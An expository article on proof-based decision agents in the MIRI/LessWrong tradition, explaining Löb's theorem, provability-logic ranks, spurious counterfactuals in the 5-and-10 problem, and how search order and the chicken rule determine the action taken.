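# How proof-based decision procedures tell actions apart when their values become provable together

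## Agents that choose by proving what their actions lead to

A proof-based agent is a program that chooses an action by searching for proofs about what each available action would lead to. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of what makes one choice better than another, and uses tools from mathematical logic. Writers on the forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked out most of it between 2010 and 2016. They wanted to know what "could have done otherwise" means for a deterministic program, which takes only one action. They proposed comparing what a formal theory proves about each action. But a theory strong enough to reason about the agent may also prove that the agent will not take certain actions, and it can then prove almost anything about what those actions would lead to.

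### The universe program and the agent

The model consists of two programs, neither of which takes any input. The universe program U returns a number, the utility obtained, and the agent A returns an action. U contains A and may run it any number of times. In slides for a talk on the subject, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev asks that both programs be "completely deterministic". He ignores how long the reasoning takes, because he wants to know what the correct decision is.

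Newcomb's problem shows why U might run A more than once. One box holds 1,000 dollars. A second box holds a million if a predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. U runs A once to determine what the second box holds and again to see which boxes the agent takes.

A searches for proofs about U, so it needs the text of U, which includes A's own text. A program can obtain its own text by quining. It stores a template of itself with one gap and fills the gap with a quotation of the template, which produces the whole program. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart for sentences in logic. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property.

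*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010) describes the basic agent. It searches all proofs up to some fixed length for utility statements, which are sentences of the form "A()=a → U()=u", and then takes the action a that it found paired with the largest u. In Newcomb's problem, where action 1 is taking only the second box and action 2 is taking both, the search finds "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000". Both follow from the text of U, whatever the text of A. The agent therefore takes only the second box and gets the million.

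The agent returns 1, so "A()=2" is false, and the implication about taking both boxes has a false premise. But the agent does take the action described in the premise of the implication it acts on, so that premise is true. If the theory proves only truths, the agent therefore gets the utility it found.

### Where the idea came from

*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) traces the origins of this approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that a decision may control the world in more places than the agent's own location. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent inferred those places itself, using an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Vladimir Nesov called this kind of influence ambient control, and Slepnev replaced the module with proof search.

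Proof-based agents set aside causal decision theory, the standard academic account, which evaluates an action by changing it in a model of the world and tracing only what the action causes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate the problem with this account using a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal reasoning assigns the other program a fixed probability p of cooperating, since nothing the agent does now can cause it to change. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection 2p+1, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists still consider defection rational. Proof-based agents rest on the opposite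 view, that cooperation is rational here. Two copies of one program return the same output, and a formal theory can prove this, so it can also prove that cooperating implies a utility of 2 and defecting a utility of 1.

Nesov makes a similar point about predictors. Suppose U forecasts the agent's choice by running a program whose code is quite different from A's but which always returns what A returns. Anyone who treats the visible call to A as the only thing under the agent's control will get Newcomb's problem wrong. A proof search doesn't need a list of the places where U depends on A in advance, because that dependence is one of the things to be proved.

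### The provability oracle and the 5-and-10 problem

The limit on proof length is awkward in a definition of good choice. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, complains that the number can't be derived from the universe program alone. The 2011 version, which Slepnev credits to Nesov and himself, gives both programs access to a provability oracle, which correctly answers whether the theory proves any given sentence. (A halting oracle is enough, because a program that searches all proofs for a given sentence halts exactly when the sentence has a proof.) No computer can run such an agent, but Soares and Fallenstein find this excusable because the agent is meant to define the best choice, not compute it. The need for an oracle may also be less of a problem than it seems, because Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*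 that the main logical tools have versions for proofs of bounded length.

The standard test case is much simpler than Newcomb's problem. A 5-dollar note and a 10-dollar note lie on a table, and the agent may take one of them.

```
U():
    if A() = 5:  return 5
    otherwise:   return 10
```

The agent A chooses between 5 and 10 in a world U that contains no predictor and no copy of A. The definition of U implies "A()=5 → U()=5" and "A()=10 → U()=10", and an agent that compares these two statements takes the 10. But an agent that uses the first utility statement it proves about each action can take the 5, if the first one it proves about taking the 10 gives a utility below 5.

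The arrow in a utility statement is the material conditional, which is true whenever its premise is false, so a true statement about an action can still mislead an agent. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post gave an example. Suppose action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but an adviser tells the agent that action 1 implies a utility of 1 and action 2 implies a utility of 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both of the adviser's statements are true, the first because the agent did not take action 1, but the agent gets 995 less than it could have. The agent therefore needs a stricter standard than truth, and provability is the candidate. How well it works depends on what a theory can prove about its own proofs.

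### What PA proves about its own proofs

The theory in question is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. Programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and one can code strings as numbers, so PA has sentences about what programs return and about what PA itself proves. For a sentence φ, write □φ for the arithmetical sentence that PA proves φ, and ⊥ for a plain contradiction such as 0=1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three facts, known as the Löb conditions, that carry most of the reasoning about □:

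- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- PA proves □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ).
- PA proves □φ → □□φ.

One might expect a fourth, that PA proves □φ→φ: what is provable is so. Löb's theorem rules this out except where it is idle. If PA proves □φ→φ, then PA already proves φ. In symbols, and as a statement that PA itself proves:

□(□φ→φ) → □φ

By the diagonal lemma, there is a self-referential sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ→φ. Suppose that PA proves □φ→φ, and reason inside PA. If □ψ, then PA proves □ψ→φ, since that is equivalent to ψ. PA also proves □ψ, by the third condition, so PA proves φ. This shows □ψ→□φ, and with the supposition, □ψ→φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So PA proves ψ, hence □ψ by the first condition, and hence φ. The argument needs only the conditions and the self-referential sentence. As Bailitis remarks in a memo on the theorem, it does not depend on how □ is spelled out in arithmetic.

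Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses its consistency. This sentence is equivalent to □⊥→⊥, so if PA proved it, PA would also prove ⊥ by Löb's theorem.

For agents that act on the results of proof searches, this means that PA can prove that a search succeeds whenever it does, but can never prove that a search fails, whatever the sentence. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if PA proved that it leaves even one sentence unproved, it would also prove its own consistency, which it does not. Barasz and colleagues call this point essential and illustrate it with a program that always defects. PA proves that the program defects, but proving that *PA has no proof of its cooperating* requires PA together with the assumption that PA is consistent. A commenter on *Payorian cooperation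 is easy with Kripke frames*, a later tutorial, met the same problem: a consistency assumption is needed even to show that a program which cooperates only if it finds a certain proof will defect against one that always defects.

So it helps to have theories stronger than PA. The notation □^n φ means φ with n boxes in front, and PA+n is PA with the added axiom ¬□^n⊥. PA+0 is PA itself, since its added axiom ¬⊥ is trivial. PA+1 adds that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥, that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1. Each theory proves the consistency of the one before. PA can express provability in any of them without a new symbol, because "PA+n proves φ" is □(¬□^n⊥ → φ).

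### Ranks

Working out by hand what PA proves about an agent that searches PA is slow and error-prone. Provability logic replaces most of this work with a small calculation. Its formulas contain only letters for sentences, the ordinary connectives and □. Its axioms are those of propositional logic, the second Löb condition and Löb's theorem, and its rules include passing from a theorem φ to □φ. The logic captures everything that PA proves, in this restricted language, about its own provability.

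A semantics of possible worlds makes provability logic easy to use. Each world sees certain others, and □φ holds at a world when φ holds at every world it sees. For provability logic, seeing must be transitive, and every walk in which each step goes from a world to one it sees must end. The tutorial just mentioned suggests thinking of these worlds as levels of quotation: what is the case, what a proof describes, and what a proof described inside that proof describes. If every letter in a formula stands for a sentence built from ⊥, connectives and boxes, the only feature of a world that matters is its rank, the length of the longest walk that starts there. The worlds can then be treated as a single chain of ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on, where a world of rank r sees exactly the worlds of lower rank.

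A world of rank 0 sees nothing. Every boxed sentence holds there vacuously, including □⊥, so rank 0 is a world in which PA is inconsistent. At rank 1, □⊥ fails, because ⊥ fails at rank 0; but □□⊥ holds, because □⊥ holds at rank 0. In general □^n⊥ holds at the ranks below n and nowhere else. The added axiom of PA+n therefore strikes out the ranks below n, and this gives the rule for evaluating every sentence about proof search:

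**At rank r, "PA+n proves φ" holds exactly when φ holds at every rank s with n ≤ s < r.**

If r is n or less, there is no such s, and the sentence holds vacuously.

In reality PA and every PA+n are consistent, but □^(r+1)⊥ holds at rank r, so no rank matches reality exactly. However, a boxed sentence can change its truth value only once as the rank increases, because once φ has failed at some rank, □φ fails at all higher ranks. The truth value of a sentence built from finitely many boxes therefore eventually stops changing, and a modal sentence is true in reality when it holds at all high enough ranks. It follows that, in reality, PA+n proves φ when φ holds at every rank from n upwards, and PA proves φ only when φ holds at every rank, including 0. Some true sentences are unprovable in PA because they fail at rank 0, the simplest example being ¬□⊥.

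This picture makes Löb's theorem easier to see. Suppose □φ→φ holds at every rank. At rank 0, □φ holds because there are no lower ranks, so φ holds. At rank 1, □φ holds because φ holds at rank 0, so φ holds there too. The same reasoning shows that φ holds at every higher rank.

### Fixed points, and a worked case

An agent's action depends on what PA proves about that same action, so its definition is circular, with A equivalent to a formula that contains A. Some circular definitions have no solution, as the liar sentence shows. In provability logic, the fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, guarantees a solution whenever the letter being defined occurs only inside boxes. The solution is an equivalent formula without that letter, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For formulas with no other free letters, the ranks show why. The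 value of a boxed formula at any rank depends only on values at lower ranks, so A's value can be worked out at rank 0, then at rank 1, and so on upward. For example, a Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is false at rank 0 and true at every higher rank. ¬□⊥ has the same values, so the two are equivalent.

A small agent serves for practice. It comes from cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*; cousin_it is the name under which Slepnev posts. Let the sentence A stand for the agent's action, with two options, true and false, and let O stand for a desirable outcome. The agent obeys

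A ↔ □(A→O)

so that A is true if PA proves that A implies O, and otherwise false.

If O is A, then A→O is A→A, which holds at every rank. So □(A→O) also holds at every rank, and A is true.

Let O be ¬A, so that the outcome is good only if A is false. Since A→¬A is equivalent to ¬A, the definition reduces to A ↔ □¬A. At rank 0 the box holds vacuously, so A is true. At rank 1 and every later rank, the box requires ¬A at rank 0, where A is true, so the box fails and A is false.

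| Rank | A, when O is A | A, when O is ¬A | □⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | false |
| 3 and above | true | false | false |

When O is ¬A, A is equivalent to □⊥, which is false, so O is true. The agent therefore gets its outcome in both cases, with A true when O is A and false when O is ¬A. PA proves A in the first case. In the second, PA does not prove ¬A, because A is true at rank 0, although PA+1 does prove it. The agent chooses the right action in that case only because its proof search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails.

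*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains how to translate programs into formulas like these. For example, a universe U pays 10 for one action and 5 for the other. An agent uses its oracle only to check whether it can prove that the first action yields 10, and takes the second action if it can't. If A means "the agent takes the first action" and O means "U returns 10", then the program for U gives O ↔ A, and the agent's program gives A ↔ □(A→O). Since O is equivalent to A, A→O is provable, so the agent takes the first action and solves the 5-and-10 problem by looking only for proofs of getting 10. Modal UDT generalises this agent to any number of outcomes. U can run the agent, so the formula for U may refer to the agent's action outside a box. The agent can't run U, because U would run the agent again without end, so the agent's formula refers to U only inside a box.

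### Fair problems

No agent does well in every universe because, as Barasz and colleagues note, for any agent X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Losing to that opponent is hardly a flaw in a theory of good choice. The usual remedy is to require success only on fair problems, also called extensional ones, where the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes and not on how it chose that action. The 5-and-10 problem is fair, and so is Newcomb's problem in the form given above, since U depends only on the output of A.

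Fairness is easy to recognise when the agent's action appears in the universe only outside boxes, because two agents that take the same action then get the same outcome by propositional logic alone. If the action appears inside a box, their outcomes can differ, because sentences with the same truth value need not be equally provable. Suppose two agents both take the 10, but PA proves this of one while only PA+1 proves it of the other. A universe that pays according to whether PA proves the agent takes the 10 will pay them differently.

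Fairness does not ensure that the agent can find out what its actions lead to. The problems on which cousin_it says proof search obviously succeeds meet a stronger condition, which is that every action implies some outcome and PA proves the implication.

### Soundness and consistency

Arguments about these agents often rule something out because PA would otherwise be inconsistent or unsound, and the difference matters. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can prove false sentences. For example, PA with the added axiom □⊥, which falsely states that PA is inconsistent, is consistent but unsound. If this theory proved a contradiction, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. In terms of ranks, the modal sentences the theory proves are those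 that hold at rank 0.

If a theory proves "A()≠a" and the agent then takes a, the theory has proved something false, so it is unsound. It would be inconsistent only if it also proved "A()=a". Slepnev's 2011 post originally used "inconsistent" at this step, but the word was changed to "unsound" in response to a reader's objection.

PA is sound, as nearly everyone who works with it believes. Someone reasoning about the agent from outside can use that belief, for example to conclude that a certain proof does not exist and that the agent will therefore act in a certain way. The agent's own search cannot reproduce this argument, because PA never proves that a statement has no proof in PA.

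## How utility statements come to be provable together

A proof-based agent can compare its actions only if its proof searches find a single value for each. PA may prove every value for one action, and then the proofs don't show what that action is worth. PA may also prove a value that several actions would achieve, in which case the proof doesn't show which of them to take.

### Every value for one action

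Suppose PA proves A()≠a. Then it also proves "A()=a → U()=u" for every number u, because the premise is provably false. Logicians call such implications vacuous. A spurious counterfactual is a utility statement that PA can prove only because it proves A()≠a.

Conversely, if PA proves both "A()=a → U()=5" and "A()=a → U()=6", it also proves A()≠a, because U returns a single number. It then proves "A()=a → U()=u" for every value u. So for any action, PA proves such a statement for at most one value or for all of them.

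In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. A procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst and picks the first action that PA proves leads to the outcome it is considering. They apply this procedure to a program that always returns Low. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it proves that Med leads to the outcome worth 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it picks Med as the best action.

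That error makes an action look too good, which can happen when the procedure evaluates a program other than itself. If PA is sound, an agent that evaluates itself and takes the action with the highest value can't make this error, because it would take an action that PA proves it doesn't take. It can still make an action look too bad, because it then avoids that action, as PA proves. This may be why *Spurious Counterfactuals*, a forum entry last edited in 2022 by Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the term to cover only "spuriously low evaluations".

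### One value for several actions

The statement "U()≥8" means that whatever action the agent actually takes yields at least 8, without naming the action. Suppose action a yields 8, b yields 10 and c yields 3, and the agent takes a if PA proves "U()≥8" and c otherwise. PA can then prove that if "U()≥8" is provable, the agent takes a, and so U()≥8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "U()≥8", so the agent takes a.

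If the agent is instead instructed to take b when it finds the proof, the same argument proves the same sentence, but this agent gets 10. If an agent has both instructions, both searches succeed, and it follows whichever comes first. None of these proofs uses a false premise, but they don't show which action the agent takes. That depends on the instruction attached to the search. The agent in *a closer look at modal bargaining agents* searches for statements of this kind and tries to tell its actions apart by how many boxes a value needs before it becomes provable.

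### The derivation of the 5-dollar choice

In the 5-and-10 problem, spurious values for the 10 appear only if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 10, and it isn't obvious why PA would prove that about an agent looking for the most money. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out how it could happen. The agent searches until it has found one utility statement for each action, then takes the action with the highest value. PA proves each of the following lines, if the two marked with an asterisk are available:

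1. A()=5 → U()=5. This follows from the text of U.
2. □(A()=5 → U()=5). PA proves that it proves line 1.
3. (∗) The agent finds the proof of "A()=5 → U()=5", and so values the 5 at 5.
4. □(A()=5) → □(A()=5). This is trivial, and serves to introduce the assumption that PA proves the agent takes the 5.
5. □(A()=5) → □(A()≠10). The agent takes only one action, and PA can prove that.
6. □(A()=5) → □(A()=10 → U()=0). The implication inside the last box is vacuous.
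7. (∗) □(A()=5) → the agent finds the proof of "A()=10 → U()=0", and so values the 10 at 0.
8. □(A()=5) → A()=5. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
9. A()=5. This follows from line 8 by Löb's theorem.

PA is sound, so the agent actually takes the 5. Any value below 5 would work in place of the 0 in line 6.

Each asterisk marks a step from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof before a competing one". In line 7, the competing proof is the genuine proof of "A()=10 → U()=10", which exists whatever the agent does. The agent values the 10 at 0 only if it finds the spurious proof first, so PA must be able to prove that the search runs in that order. The step in line 3 also depends on facts about the search order, because PA can't prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent PA would prove every value for the 5.

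### The same argument for the 10

If the argument that the agent takes the 5 needed only the existence of a proof, it would work equally well with the two notes swapped. PA proves "A()=10 → U()=10". Suppose it also proves A()=10. Then it proves A()≠5, and hence "A()=5 → U()=0". An agent that finds these two utility statements compares 10 with 0 and takes the 10. So □(A()=10) → A()=10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves A()=10. But PA already proves A()=5, and it proves that the agent doesn't do both, so PA would be inconsistent.

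The swapped argument and line 3 require conflicting results from the search. In line 3, the agent values the 5 at 5, but in the swapped argument it values the 5 at 0 if PA proves A()=10. If PA proved both claims, it would also prove that A()=10 is unprovable in PA, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So at least one of the steps must fail for any particular agent.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) claims that a Löbian proof can make an agent take an arbitrary action if the agent obeys proofs about its own behaviour. The same point limits this claim. For any action, one can design an agent that takes it because of such a proof, but no single agent does this for every action.

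The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* questions the step from "provable" to "found". On one reading, the agent would have to prove that no contrary proof comes earlier, which it can't guarantee. On the other, the agent searches only for one arbitrary statement, takes the 5 if it finds it and otherwise runs forever, so its failure is unsurprising. The objection is correct for an agent whose search order PA can prove nothing about. But the order doesn't matter for some agents, and they needn't be as odd as the one in the second reading.

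*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that chooses between 5 and 10. It spends a fixed time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "(A()=5 → U()=x) and (A()=10 → U()=y)", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the sentence with x=5 and y=0. If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the 5, whatever else it has proved. Both halves of P are then true, the second vacuously because the agent doesn't take the 10. So a proof of P implies P, and by Löb's theorem P is provable. The agent therefore takes the 5 if it searches for long enough.

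Ranks give the same answer if an oracle replaces the time limit. At rank 0 every boxed sentence holds, so the agent takes the 5. At rank 1 the search for P succeeds, because P holds at rank 0, so the agent takes the 5 again. The same happens at every higher rank.

The swapped argument doesn't work here, because the agent takes the 10 only by default and a proof that the 10 is better triggers nothing. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by building in this asymmetry. If an agent instead acts on the first comparison it proves, in either direction, its choice again depends on search order. It would take the 10 in this simple universe if it searched short proofs first, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that spurious proofs can be short too.

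*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a simpler version of the problem. An agent has one option worth 1 and another worth −100, and takes the second if and only if it can prove that it will. If B means that the agent takes the bad option, the agent obeys B ↔ □B, and B is provable by Löb's theorem. The rule is plainly foolish in this form, since a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. The same rule is harder to spot in the 5-and-10 problem because the agent appears to be comparing utilities.

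### A wrong choice without a false theorem

Once the agent has taken the 5 and got 5, everything PA proved about it is true. "A()=10 → U()=0" is true because the agent didn't take the 10, and so is "A()=10 → U()=10". The mistake is in the decision rule, which treats the 0 as what the agent would have got for taking the 10.

The choice also makes its own justification true. Slepnev notes in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that a decision based on a "silly" counterfactual can make the counterfactual true "by making its antecedent false". In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent's own search selects the true statements that lead it astray, as the misleading adviser did in the earlier example.

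Demski and Garrabrant call the error stable, since learning more or thinking longer doesn't correct it. The agent never takes the 10, so it never sees a result that conflicts with its belief that doing so would yield 0. They compare the agent with a person who knows that they will take the 10. Asked what would happen if they took the 5, the person answers that they would have to be blind. The answer is absurd but harmless, because the person still takes the 10. A formal agent may hold an equally absurd belief about the 10 and take the 5 because of it.

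### Is the conditional at fault, or the self-knowledge?

The nine-line derivation uses a vacuous implication in line 6 and knowledge of the agent's own search in lines 3 and 7. Writers on the problem disagree about which is the real fault.

Soares and Fallenstein are suspicious of the implication. They call a supposition that contradicts logic a counterpossible, and point out that people seem able to reason about some of them. For example, people can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP (if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), and their reasoning would still seem sound after a proof that P and NP differ. Classical logic can't separate such reasoning from nonsense, because a falsehood implies everything. The program that always returns Low supports their case, since the error there needs neither Löb's theorem nor an agent that knows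 itself. But that error arises in judging another program, and they report that it disappears when the procedure evaluates itself, though they still find it "not obvious" that implication is the right tool.

Slepnev similarly complains that nobody can say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one. A commenter on his post suggested that a utility statement is serious if it has a proof that uses only the text of U and ignores how A works. This test works for Newcomb's problem but, as the commenter suspected, is too strict in general. With a predictor like Nesov's, whose code differs from A's, a proof in PA may also have to use facts about how A works.

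*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* also attributes the trouble to the lack of a definition of how to construct a counterfactual. The post imagines an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. Brain scans might make it provable that the agent will picture only the 5, before anything is proved about its choice. But the agent would picture the 10 if it took the 10, so assuming that it takes the 10 leads to a contradiction, from which any utility follows. Spurious reasoning can therefore start from something other than the action itself, but this isn't a separate problem for an agent with a provability oracle, because the same two facts already imply that the agent doesn't take the 10, and PA would prove that too.

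Benson-Tilsen attributes the problem to self-knowledge, writing that "this particular kind of self-knowledge is dangerous". If PA can't prove what the search will find, the derivation stops at its starred lines, even though the implications are still material. The chicken rule prevents such knowledge by making the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, but concludes that it may be unavoidable for agents that know every consequence of their beliefs.

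An agent with a different decision rule can fall into the same trap without a vacuous implication. *Consequentialist Formal Systems* (Nesov, 2012) considers an agent that takes action a once it proves "(A()=a → U()=u) and U()≤u". Suppose it first tries to prove this for taking the 5, with u=5. If PA proves the sentence, the agent takes the 5 and gets 5, so both halves are true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the sentence, and the agent takes the 5. The only implication has a true premise, so it isn't vacuous. The error comes from "U()≤5", which limits only what the agent actually gets, not what it could have got by acting differently.

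Nesov proposed changing the premise from "A()=a" to "the theory proves A()=a". A proof that the agent takes another action would then no longer make the premise provably false, since the theory can't prove that no proof of A()=a exists. In plain PA, this change does little to solve the 5-and-10 problem. U()=10 is equivalent to A()=10, so the new statement about taking the 10 is equivalent to □(A()=10) → A()=10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that only if it already proves that the agent takes the 10.

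Nesov's fuller proposal added to the theory, for every statement S and value u, the axiom "if (S is provable → U()=u) and U()≤u, then S". Stuart Armstrong showed in a comment that these axioms make the theory inconsistent. Let S be 0=1 and let u be a known upper bound on utility. If 0=1 were unprovable, "0=1 is provable → U()=u" would be vacuously true, and the axiom would yield 0=1. The theory therefore proves that 0=1 is provable, and hence that every statement is provable. Each axiom then reduces to "U()=u → S", and since U() takes one of finitely many values, the theory proves every S. Armstrong suggested replacing the axioms with a rule of inference, and mentioned relevance logics, which restrict how an implication can be used. Nesov accepted the refutation but preferred to keep the standard rules.

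Conditional probability doesn't avoid the problem either. If an agent is certain that it won't take the 10, calculating the expected utility of taking it requires dividing zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant argue that doubt, which some people say a real agent always has, makes the value defined but doesn't make it sensible. For example, an agent might think that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, expect the damage to lead to disaster, and so always turn left.

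Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, gives it experience of the results. But an action taken unpredictably can have different consequences from the same action taken as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard. An interviewer who can read the applicant's character may miss a single random theft but would never hire a habitual thief.

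*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) addresses Löb's theorem directly. It argues that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences, and offers two logics that avoid this. An agent that reasoned in a logic without Löb's theorem could not take the last step of the nine-line derivation. The error with the program that always returns Low would remain, because it needs only a vacuous implication.

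Another approach keeps material implication but applies it to different programs. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent reason about copies of itself, each altered to take a given action at this one decision. The copy altered to take the 10 does take it, so no premise is false. A commenter objected that this restores a clean boundary between the agent and its world, which the proof-based approach was meant to work without. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar substitution and agrees that it gives correct values when the outcome depends only on the action, but sets it aside because the aim is to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction.

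The boundary has a drawback in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *a rephrasing of and footnote to an embedded agency proposal* considers an opponent that cooperates only if doing so gets the other agent to cooperate. An altered copy never changes its action, so the opponent defects against every copy. The agent reasons about these copies, so it defects too. According to the post, the result is very sensitive to the opponent's decision theory.

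## Search order and the chicken rule

The nine-line derivation of the 5-dollar choice works only if PA can prove which proofs the agent finds first. Benson-Tilsen studies an agent whose search order is simple and known, and works out which action it takes. Most orders can lead this agent to a bad action. The order that never leads it to one has the same effect as the chicken rule, an older remedy that makes the agent take any action it proves it won't take.

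### An agent that stores the first value it can prove

For each action a_1 to a_n, the agent has an ordered list of the possible utilities. It goes down the list for a_i, asking a provability oracle whether PA proves "A()=a_i → U()=u" for each u, and stores the first u for which this is provable. It then takes the action with the highest stored value, breaking ties in favor of the highest index. The oracle lets the agent detect any proof that exists, so the starred steps of the derivation now depend only on how the lists begin.

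The universe is fair. It is also transparent, meaning that for each action a_i there is a utility u_i such that PA proves "A()=a_i → U()=u_i". We call u_i the true value of a_i and write f_i for the first utility on a_i's list.

The agent always stores either u_i or f_i. Transparency guarantees that the search stops at u_i at the latest. If it stops earlier, at some other utility, PA proves two utilities for a_i and therefore all of them, so the search stops at f_i. The rest of the list therefore doesn't affect what the agent does. PA can also carry out this argument, which the next proof relies on.

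### Which action the agent takes

The result uses three definitions. In all of them, a tie counts in favour of the action with the higher number.

- a_k is *above* a_i if its true value is higher, u_k > u_i. Otherwise it is *below* a_i.
- a_k *dominates* a_i if u_k > f_i and f_k > f_i. Both its true value and its first-tried value must beat the first-tried value of a_i.
- a_k is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

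Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent takes the one safe action. If the agent takes a_k, the value it stored for a_k is the true value, u_k, because PA is sound.

If the agent takes a_k, no a_i below a_k can dominate it. Suppose one did. Inside PA, if PA proves A()≠a_k, the agent stores f_k for a_k. It stores f_i or u_i for a_i, and both are higher than f_k, so it doesn't take a_k. PA therefore proves □(A()≠a_k) → A()≠a_k, and by Löb's theorem it proves A()≠a_k. This is false, because the agent does take a_k.

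Suppose a_k fails to dominate some a_i above it. The agent preferred a_k, so it stored a value lower than u_k for a_i. That value can't be u_i, which is higher than u_k, so it is f_i. Since u_k is higher than f_i, a_k can fail to dominate a_i only if f_k is lower than f_i. PA can prove that the agent stores f_i, because whenever PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. So PA can prove that if A()≠a_k were provable, the agent would compare f_k with the higher f_i and not take a_k. By Löb's theorem, PA again proves the false statement A()≠a_k, so a_k must dominate every action above it.

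So a_k is the only safe action. Any action above a_k is unsafe because a_k is below it and dominates it. To be safe, an action below a_k would have to dominate a_k, and none does.

The better of two actions wins unless the worse one dominates it. The worse one dominates when the better action's list starts below both the worse action's true value and the start of the worse action's list. The relation is transitive, so a single pass through the actions finds the one the agent takes.

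### The 5-and-10 problem under different orders

The table applies the theorem to the 5-and-10 problem. The symbol ∞ stands for an extra entry that ranks above every utility and that the universe never yields.

| First value tried for the 5 | First value tried for the 10 | Ties go to | Stored for the 5 | Stored for the 10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | either | 5 | 0 | the 5 |
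| 0 | 0 | the 10 | 0 | 10 | the 10 |
| 0 | 0 | the 5 | 5 | 0 | the 5 |
| 10 | 10 | the 10 | 10 | 10 | the 10 |
| 10 | 10 | the 5 | 5 | 10 | the 10 |
| ∞ | ∞ | either | 5 | 10 | the 10 |

If the agent first tries a value of 5 for taking the 5 and a value of 0 for taking the 10, taking the 5 dominates taking the 10, because the true value of taking the 5 and the first value tried for it both exceed 0. This argument fills in the starred steps of the nine-line derivation.

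If both lists start at 0, the choice depends on the tie-break. When ties go to the 10, the agent stores 0 for both notes at rank 0, where every statement is provable, and takes the 10. At rank 1, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 5, so the agent stores a spurious 0 for the 5 and takes the 10 again, as it does at every higher rank. It takes the 10 without finding out what the other note is worth, so it would do the same if that note were worth a million.

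Starting both lists at 10, the top of the scale, gives the right action whichever way ties go. If ties go to the 10, the agent stores a spurious value of 10 for the 5, but this does no harm because the real 10 wins the tie. Putting ∞ first removes this spurious value. If ties again go to the 10, the agent stores ∞ for both actions at rank 0 and takes the 10. At rank 1, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 5, so the agent stores ∞ for the 5 and takes it. From rank 2 on, PA can rule out neither action, and the agent compares the values 5 and 10.

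### Why the lists have to start at the top

If every list starts with ∞, no true value exceeds a first-tried value, so no action dominates another and the agent takes the one with the highest true value. Starting every list with the highest possible utility, if there is one, has the same effect. Benson-Tilsen adds the corollary that no other ordering of the lists guarantees the best result if one knows only which actions and utilities are possible.

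To see why, let a_i be the action whose list starts lowest, and suppose some possible utility y is higher than f_i. The universe might return y for another action a_k. Since the list for a_k starts higher, a_k dominates a_i, and the agent never takes a_i, however high its utility.

The last step needs a utility higher than y, so the corollary has a small exception, but only when the scale has a maximum. Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, and ties go to the 10-dollar action. That action's list starts at 5 and the other list starts at 10. The other action can dominate only if it yields more than 5, which means it yields 10, and no action can yield more than that. The list of the action that wins all ties can therefore start one step below the maximum.

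The paper covers only agents that store one value per action and take the action with the largest value. Its author later found an argument without this restriction and regards the paper as obsolete. In the later argument, the agent can be any program that queries the oracle about utility statements and then halts with an action. In a transparent universe, an action is either *open*, meaning that PA proves only its true value, or *closed*, meaning that PA proves every value for it. The agent's choice depends only on which actions are closed and on the values of the open ones.

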